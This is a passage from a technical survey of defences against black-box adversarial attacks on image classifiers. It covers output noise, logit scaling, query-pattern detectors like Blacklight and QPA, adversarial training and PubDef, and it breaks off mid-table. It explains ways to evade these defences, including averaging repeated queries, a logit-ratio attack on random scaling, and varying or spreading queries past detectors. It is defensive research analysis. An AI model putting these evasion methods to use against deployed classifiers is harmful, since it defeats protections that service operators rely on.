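A transfer attacker normally uses the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping at the decision boundary, so many successful examples end up well inside the wrong region. If the true margin is −3 and the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of 1.4, the model returns the correct label only 1.7% of the time. At a margin of −0.5 it does so 36% of the time, so noise corrects the model's output for some examples that barely crossed the boundary.

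Input noise moves a picture very little along the target's gradient, because nearly all of the noise points in other directions. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, noise with standard deviation $\nu = 0.02$ has an $\ell_2$ length of about 7.8, but it typically moves the picture by only 0.02 along the gradient. A transferred perturbation that changes every pixel value by 0.05 has a length of 19.4. Even if its cosine with the gradient is only 0.1, it moves the picture by 1.9 along the gradient, about 100 times as far as the noise does.

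Boundary Defense has no effect on an example that the target mislabels confidently, because it adds no noise when the top score is above $\theta$. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the noise in their own defence leaves the average output unchanged, every adversarial example for the original network is still adversarial for the randomised one. The noise makes these examples harder to find by querying, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who finds them on a surrogate.

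### The 2026 comparison

*Random Logit Scaling* tested all four approaches with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. It describes its version of Boundary Defense as noise on the logits, with a single parameter, $c = 1$. Aithal and Li's published defence has a threshold and a noise level, so the Boundary Defense row below may not represent it. Each cell gives the success rates of NES, Bandits, Square and SignHunter, in that order.

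| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: accuracy lost | Success rates | ImageNet, ResNet-50: accuracy lost | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5%, 100%, 100%, 100% | – | 99.3%, 99.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.78 points | 96.3%, 46.6%, 89.8%, 73.7% | 0.9 points | 97.0%, 53.2%, 85.9%, 64.5% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 3.44 points | 88.4%, 54.9%, 79.0%, 60.3% | 2.1 points | 83.8%, 53.3%, 75.5%, 52.2% |
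| Feature noise | 0.64 points | 84.9%, 57.5%, 70.9%, 45.1% | 0.2 points | 79.6%, 67.5%, 77.5%, 58.0% |
| Output noise, c = 1 | 0.44 points | 87.4%, 51.1%, 66.2%, 43.1% | 2.2 points | 78.4%, 82.3%, 87.8%, 76.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4%, 25.7%, 59.9%, 18.8% | 0 | 57.8%, 54.2%, 59.6%, 24.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0%, 1.6%, 43.1%, 17.9% | 0 | 56.9%, 27.5%, 48.5%, 21.4% |

RLS with the widest range has the best result in every column and loses no accuracy. Square's successful attacks against it on ImageNet needed only 14 queries on average, so most of them succeeded with the first few large patches.

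RLS harms confidence scores more than ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised the expected calibration error from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%, while feature and output noise left it almost unchanged. Even the higher figure understates the harm from the widest range, because this classifier already gives most pictures a score close to 100%. On a harder task with more uncertain pictures, scores that are almost always 100% would mislead users more often.

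The attacks in this table use fixed settings, which favours the defender. Qin and colleagues tuned Square's patch size and the number of repeats against their own defence. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise $\nu = 0.02$, the tuned attack succeeded on 89.9% of pictures, compared with 75.5% in the table on the same 1,000 pictures. Fine-tuning the network and raising the noise to 0.05 lowered the success rate only to 85.4%, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 3.75 points lower than without a defence.

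### Averaging over repeated queries

If the noise is independent from one query to the next, an attacker can send the same picture $k$ times and average the answers. The standard error falls with the square root of $k$:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt k}$$

In the example with margins of 3.1 and 2.8, the attacker picks the wrong picture 44% of the time after one query each. This falls to 37% with 5 queries each, 32% with 10 and 7% with 100. Halving the noise in the average takes four times as many queries, so averaging helps only if the more accurate comparisons make up for having fewer of them.

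*Random Logit Scaling* measured this by running the Square attack against a ResNet-18 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack could take up to 1,000 steps, so with 10 repeats it could make up to 10,000 queries. The first column uses a much smaller query budget than the previous table.

| Defence | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
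| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Output noise, c = 1 | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

A wider range of multipliers takes more repeats to average out, as the paper states, but only slightly more for the logits themselves. The standard deviation of the multiplier $m$ is 52% of its mean for the range from 0.5 to 10, and 58% for the range from 0.5 to 1,000. The extra protection more likely comes from top scores that round to 1, because averaging repeated scores of 1 still gives 1.

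In a separate test with 25 repeats on 1,000 pictures, Square's success rate against the widest range rose to 75.7%, with an average of 889 queries. Going from 10 to 25 repeats reduces the standard error by only 37%, so averaging alone hardly explains the increase. Whatever the cause, that average is well within the 10,000 queries allowed in the main comparison, where Square's success rate against RLS was 43.1%.

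Averaging can also help when the total number of queries stays the same. With 10,000 queries in all and $\nu = 0.02$, Qin and colleagues raised Square's success rate on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 from 69.9% with one query per picture to 83.8% with 5 and 87.9% with 10. On an ImageNet Inception-v3, it rose from 64.7% to 80.0% and 82.9%. NES's success rate on ImageNet fell from 23.8% to 21.9% because it ran out of queries before taking enough steps.

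Nguyen and colleagues' VGG-19 fared worst. With 10 repeats and 10,000 queries, the Square attack cut its accuracy from 30.6% to 3.2% with input noise, and from 61.0% to 23.1% with feature noise. Javeri and colleagues cite averaging as one reason for making GCD deterministic.

Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has limited power, because even endless repeats give the attacker only a smoothed version of the original margin. But the defended classifier also classifies noisy pictures, so a picture with a clearly negative smoothed margin will usually fool it. An attacker can therefore minimise the smoothed margin instead.

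### A ratio that random scaling can't hide

RLS multiplies every logit by the same number, and that number cancels in a ratio. Let $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the three highest logits. Then

$$\frac{m z_{(1)} - m z_{(2)}}{m z_{(1)} - m z_{(3)}} = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Logits of 6, 4 and 1 give a ratio of $2/5 = 0.4$. Multiplying them by $m = 5$ gives 30, 20 and 5, and the ratio is still $10/25 = 0.4$. Because the ratio is the same for any multiplier, the attacker can get it from a single query, without averaging.

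The ratio also falls as the attack progresses. The small change to the cat picture gave logits of 5.5, 4.3 and 1, which lowered the ratio from 0.4 to 0.27. The ratio reaches zero at the decision boundary. A Square attacker could therefore keep each change that lowers the ratio, instead of each one that lowers the margin. In 2020, Croce and Hein built a loss on such a ratio for white-box tests, where very large logits can make the usual loss too flat to follow.

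The method needs at least three classes, because a classifier with two outputs, such as a spam filter, has only one gap, and random scaling hides its size. The method also needs enough numerical precision. In the threat model of *Random Logit Scaling*, the service returns the scaled logits, so the ratio between gaps is easy to compute. If the service returns confidence scores instead, the attacker can recover the gaps from the logarithms of the scores, unless the third score has rounded to zero.

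For logits of 6, 4 and 1 and a range from 0.5 to 10, the third score is never below about $10^{-22}$, which a 32-bit number can still hold. With a range up to 1,000, it rounds to zero on about 98% of queries, so the attacker would need around 50 queries for each usable answer. Rounding scores to four decimal places would leave the third score above zero on only about one query in six, even with the narrower range, and the ratio would still be imprecise on those queries.

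*Random Logit Scaling* claims that its defence works against score-based attacks in general, because it corrupts the information that all their losses use. The ratio is a counterexample that the paper doesn't test. Its adaptive test of RLS uses averaging to remove the random multiplier, which is slower than cancelling it with one division. A defender could make the ratio unreliable by adding separate noise to each logit, but the label would then sometimes change near the decision boundary, and RLS would lose its main advantage over the other three defences.

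## Defences that look for attack patterns in queries

A defender can monitor the queries instead of changing the scores. In stateful detection, the defender stores past queries and looks for the patterns that attacks leave. This doesn't change the classifier or its answers to queries that the detector lets through.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed an early defence of this kind. The defender keeps a separate query history for each user account and uses a small neural network to turn each queried image into a short list of numbers. If a new query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history, the defender bans the account.

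### How Blacklight recognises a near copy

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, pool the queries of all users and compare compact fingerprints. The defender first rounds each pixel value $x$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, into a coarse bucket:

$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + s) \bmod 255}{q} \right\rfloor$$

Here $s$ is a secret random offset and $q$ is the bucket width, normally 50. With an offset of 20, a pixel value of 102 falls into bucket 2, as does every other value from 80 to 129, so most small changes to a pixel don't change its bucket.

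The defender then writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window along it, 20 values wide for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. A hash function turns the contents of each window into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows, and the defender stores only the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one earlier picture, Blacklight flags the new query and the service refuses to answer it.

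The hashes look random, so the 50 highest act as a random sample of the windows. Two pictures therefore match when they share more than about half their windows.

### Why both kinds of query attack leave near copies

The Square attack changes one patch of the current picture at a time. On a 224 by 224 picture, a patch 50 pixels wide touches about 7% of Blacklight's windows, so the new query and the current picture share at least 93% of them. In NES, the test points for one gradient estimate differ from each other by far less than the width of a bucket.

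Decision-based attacks also build each query on earlier ones. HopSkipJump tests many points very close to the same image on the decision boundary, and its binary search produces increasingly similar blends of two images. The first few blends still differ a lot, which probably explains why Blacklight needs about seven queries to detect HopSkipJump and only two to detect NES.

Most of these queries are not yet adversarial examples, so a detector that examines one image at a time has little to detect. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents another similarity-based detector, notes that methods for detecting finished adversarial examples don't work on the intermediate queries.

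A transfer attacker does the whole search on a surrogate model and submits only the final image. The defender's records contain no near copies of that image unless someone has already submitted the original.

### Judging a whole sequence

Blacklight compares a new query with one earlier query at a time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided they are more alike than most unrelated pictures are. The links join related queries into a group. The group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links:

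$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{links}} \text{share of matching hashes}$$

If an attacker varies the queries so much that each shares only 20% of its hashes with its nearest predecessor, none will reach Blacklight's threshold of 50%. But 100 such queries form a group with 99 links and a total score of 19.8, while two holiday photographs of the same tower might score 0.3. Query provenance analysis (QPA) picks out groups with unusually high scores, then uses a neural network to check whether the pattern of links looks like an attack.

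The method that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 also starts by collecting runs of similar pictures, using coarser rounding than Blacklight and extra randomness. It then takes the class predicted for the first picture in a run and follows that class's score from query to query. An attacker who builds on earlier answers tends to produce a trend in the scores. Lee and colleagues look for one with the Ljung–Box test, whose standard form is

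$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart. For 15 queries and $h = 1$, a correlation of 0.6 gives $Q = 6.6$. Unrelated scores would produce a value that high only about 1% of the time, which is below the method's cut-off of 2.5%, so the defender flags the run. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7, which is unremarkable.

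The defender reads these scores on the server, so the method works even when users see only labels. It can also be combined with a defence that alters the returned scores, because the detector can use the unaltered ones.

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) presents a detector that learns patterns in how an attacker changes one query into the next, rather than monitoring the images themselves.

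### Detection rates and speed

The table gives the share of an attack's queries that each detector flagged on ImageNet, followed by the average number of queries before the first detection. Li, Shan and colleagues did not test the Square attack.

| Attack | Output used | Blacklight, own tests | Blacklight, retested with QPA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99.4%, 2 | 98%, 2.1 | 99%, 17.7 |
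| Square | Scores | – | 98%, 2.0 | 99%, 17.8 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 98.7%, 7 | 95%, 6.2 | 98%, 17.7 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 95.1%, 42 | 3%, 9.4 | 99%, 18.6 |
| SurFree | Labels | 97.6%, 7 | 5%, 7.7 | 99%, 18.4 |

The two sets of Blacklight results agree except on the Boundary Attack and SurFree, a geometric label-only attack. Li, Shan and colleagues ran targeted versions of both, while Li, Zhang and colleagues ran untargeted ones, which need far fewer queries. Blacklight catches the Boundary Attack only after its steps have become small, so a short attack may be mostly over by then. But Li, Zhang and colleagues also state that none of these attacks succeeded against Blacklight, which is hard to reconcile with it missing 97% of the Boundary Attack's queries.

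QPA detected a smaller share of queries from label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. It flagged 89% of HopSkipJump's queries and 81% of SurFree's, compared with 99% for NES and 100% for Square.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among ordinary pictures and stills from fixed cameras. The table gives the share of attack queries detected on ImageNet, then the false-alarm rate.

| Attack | Output used | Blacklight | Two-phase method |
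|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Scores | 87%, 46% | 100%, 7% |
| Square | Scores | 94%, 37% | 100%, 3% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 98%, 37% | 100%, 4% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 83%, 49% | 98%, 9% |

The paper defines the false-alarm rate in two different ways, as the share of benign queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are benign, so the figures are useful only for comparing the two columns. The two-phase method took about 45 queries to detect an attack on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10.

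### False alarms and storage

Blacklight rarely flags unrelated pictures. It flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures and the same percentage of Flickr photographs that shared a search keyword. Li, Shan and colleagues had first removed exact duplicates, about 1.3% of the Flickr set. A real service would have to handle duplicates separately, perhaps by returning the stored answer. If the service also randomised its scores, returning the stored answer would stop attackers from averaging out the randomness with exact repeats, though not with near copies.

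Video is harder because successive frames can look almost the same. On a collection of face videos, Li, Shan and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 1.74% for Blacklight, while Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 31.68% for Blacklight and 0.23% for QPA. Fewer than 6% of the frames were exact copies, so removing duplicates doesn't explain the gap between the two Blacklight figures.

Lee and colleagues found that stricter settings removed Blacklight's false alarms but cut its average detection rate on ImageNet to 54%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of fingerprints, so better tuning can't entirely remove the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

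Using the scores helps avoid false alarms because similar pictures don't always produce a trend in the scores. In a separate test with successive camera frames, the two-phase method flagged none of 100 sequences on either dataset, while Blacklight flagged nearly all of them. The two-phase method might still flag a car driving steadily towards a camera as an attack.

Even low false-alarm rates matter on a large service. Li, Shan and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million pictures a day. At that volume, QPA's average false-alarm rate of 0.04% would mean 120,000 wrongly refused pictures a day, and a rate of 0.37% would mean 1.1 million.

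Score-based and decision-based attacks require the same amount of storage to defend against, because the defender has to record every query before knowing which ones belong to an attack. Blacklight needs about 2 GB per million queries, or 600 GB a day at Facebook's volume. QPA's storage also grows in proportion to the number of queries, but it keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. Lee and colleagues report a maximum of about 25 MB for sequences of roughly 30,000 queries. Blacklight's fingerprints for that many queries would take 48 MB, so QPA saves only about half.

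### Spreading and varying the queries

Banning accounts works only if the defender can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. In an example from Li, Shan and colleagues, an attacker who opened a new account after each ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries and completed the attack. Blacklight and QPA therefore pool all users' queries and refuse individual queries rather than ban accounts.

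Attackers can also learn from refusals which queries were too similar. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used this feedback to vary their queries, and raised attack success against several detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%. More recently, Liu and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected none of their label-only attacks after they added random variation to the queries.

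Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA against Feng and colleagues' attack method on four datasets. When their results are averaged by attack type, the method's success rate against Blacklight is 79% for score-based attacks and 77% for decision-based ones. Against QPA, it is about 4% for both. Feng and colleagues designed their method to evade detectors that compare individual queries, so an attack designed for QPA might do better.

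Lee and colleagues' test is weaker evidence. The same method never succeeded against their similarity check within 50,000 queries, but they tried only 20 pictures per dataset. They were also probably running a less effective version of the method, because it never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, where Li, Zhang and colleagues found success rates of 98% for the Boundary Attack and 82% for HopSkipJump.

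### Attacks that finish early

A detector that judges whole sequences of queries can't detect an attack until it has enough queries to examine. QPA examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its failures on CIFAR-10 to attacks that succeeded within ten queries.

This delay matters more now that label-only attacks are so fast. QPA usually detects an attack after 18 queries, and the two-phase method after 45. DPAttack's results on an undefended ResNet-50 suggest that it would have succeeded on more than a third of pictures by the 18th query and about half by the 45th, though neither defence's paper tested DPAttack. Blacklight reacts sooner. When Li, Shan and colleagues thinned out recorded attacks to 50 queries, it still detected 89% of Boundary Attacks and all of the other four kinds. However, it is much easier to evade by varying the queries.

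Attacks that need few queries also weaken the argument that resets give attackers little help. Blacklight and QPA clear their records about once a day to limit storage, so an attacker could stop when detected and continue the next day. Li, Zhang and colleagues divide 6,721 queries per attack by about 20 queries a day, and estimate that such an attack would take 333 days on average. The same calculation gives less than a week for DPAttack, which averages 131 queries.

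### Transferred examples and surrogate training

Li, Shan and colleagues state that Blacklight cannot stop examples transferred from a surrogate, and they suggest combining it with a classifier trained to resist them. The 2019 paper on stateful detection also relies on a separate defence against transfer. QPA and the two-phase method cannot stop transferred examples either, because they look for patterns across a sequence of queries and a transfer attack can submit a single finished image.

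Blacklight can also detect hybrid attacks, which start from a surrogate's adversarial examples and then refine them by querying the target. Li, Shan and colleagues tested two such attacks that use more than 1,000 queries on average, and Blacklight detected both after two queries. But a transferred example that works at the first attempt needs no refinement, so there is no pattern of queries to detect.

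When attackers query the target to train a surrogate, the patterns in their queries depend on the images they use. In Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind, nearly all the training images were altered copies of earlier ones, so a similarity detector might flag them if its rounding hid the alterations. DFMS-HL can copy a model using unrelated photographs, which need be no more alike than the images honest users send.

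PRADA, a detector designed for model theft, looks for this kind of activity by checking whether the distances among an account's queries have an unusual distribution. It can therefore detect a suspicious set of queries even if none are near copies of each other. But an attacker can split the queries among many accounts, and pooling all users' queries to counter this makes PRADA less accurate, because each new query barely changes the overall distribution. PRADA is also slow. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images, Li, Shan and colleagues measured a delay of 3.4 seconds per query, compared with 0.05 seconds for the classifier itself.

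## Defences that change the classifier itself

Query detectors and altered scores make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them. A defender can instead retrain the classifier so that fewer exist. If none remain within the perturbation budget around an image, no attack limited to that budget can succeed on it, whether the attacker uses scores, labels or a surrogate model.

### Adversarial training

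Ordinary training looks for the network $h$ with the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the network with the lowest average loss on the worst permitted version of each picture. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, follow earlier work by Madry and colleagues and write the goal as

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(h(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

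The maximum stands for an attacker who picks the most damaging change within the budget, and the minimum stands for the defender's training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is the iterative I-FGSM attack, often started from a random point. For each batch of pictures, the defender attacks the current network, then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

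The defender pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures. A network's accuracy against the worst possible change is a lower bound on its accuracy against every attack with the same budget, including attacks not yet invented, a guarantee that altering the scores does not provide.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran all three kinds of attack on the same CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34 networks. For transfer, they report accuracy under the strongest of 264 attacks, which pair 24 public surrogates with 11 attack methods. For HopSkipJump, they report the average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation after 1,000 queries, so higher is better for the defender.

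| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Strongest transfer attack | Square, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.028 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 0.154 |

The label-only attacker needs a perturbation more than five times as large against the adversarially trained network, and that perturbation is far above the common budget of 8/255 (0.031). On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's average perturbation was about 0.20 with or without adversarial training, probably because 1,000 queries were too few to get close to either network's boundary. The perturbation for GeoDA, a geometric label-only attack, did differ on ImageNet, at 0.119 without adversarial training and 0.166 with it.

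### What it costs, and where it fails

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. In Chen and colleagues' 2022 tests of AAA, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28 classified 87.02% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network. After 2,500 Square queries, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 67.44%, about 13 points lower than that of the network with AAA-linear. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 kept 51.11%, about 11 points less than with AAA-linear.

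AAA did better than adversarial training in those results, but it does practically nothing against transfer attacks. The strongest transfer attack in the table above reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

Robust networks are still less accurate on unattacked images than undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with an undefended reference that reaches 99.44%. With a budget of 8/255, the robust networks classify 82% to 94% of unattacked images correctly, and 27% to 64% under AutoAttack. A substantial penalty remains against undefended networks of the same architecture, so the choice of architecture doesn't explain it. The exception is a small $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where some robust networks match the reference.

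Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with nine others from the past five years that have the same aim. Using a larger network is another approach. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, is a WideResNet-94-16, which is far deeper and wider than the networks in most of the tests described here.

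Adversarial training also protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. Chen and colleagues ran the Square attack under $\ell_2$ budgets, using 2,500 queries, on two adversarially trained networks, one trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and the other on $\ell_2$.

| $\ell_2$ budget | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on $\ell_\infty$ | 78.97% | 66.79% | 50.97% | 36.24% | 25.19% |
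| Trained on $\ell_2$ | 85.64% | 76.34% | 61.64% | 45.22% | 28.56% |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from larger perturbations. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so the last two columns allow longer perturbations than any the first network was trained on. But at a budget of 1.5, which is below that length, the network's accuracy is still 16 points lower than under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. An $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and move each of them much further than 8/255, and the $\ell_\infty$ training never covered such changes.

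### Borrowing adversarial examples from other networks

Running ten attack steps for every training picture took too much computation for ImageNet in 2017, so defenders tried a single step. Tramèr and colleagues found that this can fail because training equally rewards two ways of lowering the loss on single-step examples. The network can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each picture that a single gradient step no longer produces an effective attack.

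On an ordinary Inception-v3, a single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach. On an Inception-v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples, it achieved 7%. The trained network's gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, so the loss had not gone flat, but the gradient pointed the wrong way. Single-step examples computed on the trained network produced an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on an undefended Inception-v4 produced 36.3%. The single-step attack did worse with full access to the network than with a surrogate, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

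Ensemble adversarial training avoids the problem by adding adversarial examples to the training data that were made on other networks, which the defender trained beforehand and keeps fixed. The network being trained can't weaken these examples by distorting its own loss surface, and they resemble the images a transfer attacker would submit. Tramèr and colleagues report better robustness to examples from networks not used in training, and their best network won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences against adversarial examples. They also prove a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, provided these are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training, which a defender can't check in advance.

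### Ensembles whose members disagree

Another approach combines several networks and trains them to have different weaknesses, so that a picture that fools one is unlikely to fool the rest. In DVERGE, each member trains on adversarial examples made from the other members, with a loss that pushes their internal features apart. TRS directly penalises the cosine between the members' gradients and the length of each gradient, the two quantities that determine how much a transferred change raises the target's loss.

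Sitawarin and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 against the same 264 transfer attacks.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| Adversarial training alone | 85.3% | 68.8% |

Most of the robustness of the combined versions comes from adversarial training. One reason may be that the members differ from one another but not necessarily from the attacker's surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to fix this by applying the TRS penalties between a single new network and a set of fixed public ones. This raised accuracy under the strongest transfer attack from 30.1% to 49.9%, still well short of plain adversarial training.

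Disagreement between ensemble members gives little protection against query attacks either, because the attacker works on the ensemble's combined output and doesn't need an example to transfer between members. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a TRS ensemble of three small networks kept 23.91% accuracy after 2,500 queries from the Square attack.

### PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues' own defence, PubDef, gives up on the worst case. They assume that the attacker downloads public networks, runs known attacks on them and submits the results, but can't train a surrogate or make long series of queries. The attacker's choices are then a finite list of pairs, each a surrogate and an attack method. The defender minimises

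$$L\big(h(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(h(x_i'), y\big),$$

where $x_i'$ is the picture that pair $i$ produces and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that pair. In practice, drawing one pair at random for each training step works about as well as anything more elaborate.

They arrived at a single network trained against all four surrogates by treating the problem as a game. In the first version, the defender trained four networks, each against one surrogate, and picked among them at random, while the attacker picked a surrogate. When both sides played optimally, the defender classified 73.0% of pictures correctly. The single network classified 90.4% to 96.3% correctly, depending on the surrogate used in the attack.

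The choice of surrogates matters more than their number. The defender takes one from each of four groups of networks: ordinary ones, those adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes, those adversarially trained on $\ell_2$ changes, and those trained to cope with blur, noise and similar corruptions. With all four surrogates, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack was 88.6%. It fell to 83.4% when only the ordinary surrogate was left out, to 60.1% without the $\ell_2$ surrogate, and to 56.9% without the corruption surrogate. Training on all 24 public networks instead of four added only about one point to accuracy.

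On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest of the 264 attacks, about 20 points more than adversarial training. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 96.1%, almost the same as without a defence. Under attack, a PubDef ResNet-50 kept 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 36.2% for an adversarially trained one, and PubDef kept 50.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.8% for adversarial training.

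The last two comparisons look unfair to adversarial training. The surrogate lists for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 each include a network that appears to be the adversarially trained baseline. If so, the attacker had the baseline's exact gradients, and the "transfer" attack on it was really a white-box attack. This would explain why the ImageNet baseline kept 57.6% under 1,000 queries from the Square attack but only 36.2% under transfer. The CIFAR-10 list has no such overlap, so the 20-point lead there is the better estimate.

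PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks, all of them PGD, and held up well against the others. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the strongest attack used in training and 88.6% under the strongest attack overall. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. Attacks made on an ensemble of four surrogates did no better than the strongest single-surrogate attack. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space of possible perturbations. Their measurements support this for robust surrogates, whose perturbations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.23 with each other. For ordinary surrogates the figure was only 0.04, so this doesn't explain why PubDef also withstands attacks from them.

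All 11 attack methods date from 2022 or earlier and exclude OPS and the other strong recent methods. Sitawarin and colleagues also list attackers who train a private surrogate as a limitation. Such an attacker could train the surrogate with the published PubDef recipe, which needs only public networks and suitable training images. Nobody seems to have measured how well adversarial examples from one PubDef network transfer to another.

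PubDef is much weaker against query attacks than against transfer attacks. On its own, it kept 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 Square queries, and HopSkipJump fooled it with an average perturbation of 0.047, compared with 0.154 for adversarial training. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. PubDef moves the decision boundary away from inputs in the directions that transfer attacks use but leaves it close in others, where a query attacker can find it.

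Sitawarin and colleagues therefore combined PubDef with Qin and colleagues' input noise. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy after 1,000 Square queries.

| Noise | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3%, 0.2% | 85.3%, 67.3% | 96.1%, 8.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.0%, 53.2% | 85.2%, 76.5% | 92.6%, 75.6% |
| 0.02 | 89.2%, 66.2% | 85.0%, 78.9% | 88.9%, 79.8% |

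With enough noise, PubDef matches the robustness of adversarial training and is about four percentage points more accurate on clean inputs. But the noise provides most of that protection. Without it, PubDef's accuracy under attack is 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for an adversarially trained network. The attacker in this test also did not repeat queries to average out the noise.

### Training settings that favour one attack or the other

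Every defence so far in this section adds something to training. Zimmer and Karame instead studied how much a defender can gain by adjusting settings that every training run already has. They varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero), momentum (which carries over part of the previous adjustment) and the batch size (the number of pictures behind each adjustment). They changed one setting at a time and trained each network three times.

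The table gives the results for the learning rate on CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18, ten surrogates and 500-query Square attack as the test described earlier.

| Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Under transfer | Under Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate makes a network more robust to transfer attacks but more vulnerable to Square. A thousandfold reduction from the default gains 48 points against transfer and loses 13 against Square. Less weight decay and larger batches also helped against transfer attacks and tended to hurt against query-based ones, though these effects were smaller for networks trained on all the data. Changing the momentum had almost no effect on those networks.

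The trade-off is much worse on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 69% to 47%.

Zimmer and Karame also averaged the outputs of several networks. At the default learning rate, seven networks each trained on all of CIFAR-10 had 96% ordinary accuracy, 0% accuracy under transfer attacks and 40% under Square. When each of the seven trained on a separate seventh of the data, the figures were 86%, 63% and 41%. Splitting the data gave more protection against transfer than any learning rate did for a single network, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points.

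They ran a genetic search over 100 combinations of settings to find out whether one combination could defend against both attacks. The search selected for high ordinary accuracy and for high accuracy under whichever attack lowered it more. The last row, for adversarial training, is calculated from the differences they report.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Under transfer | Under Square |
|---|---|---|---|
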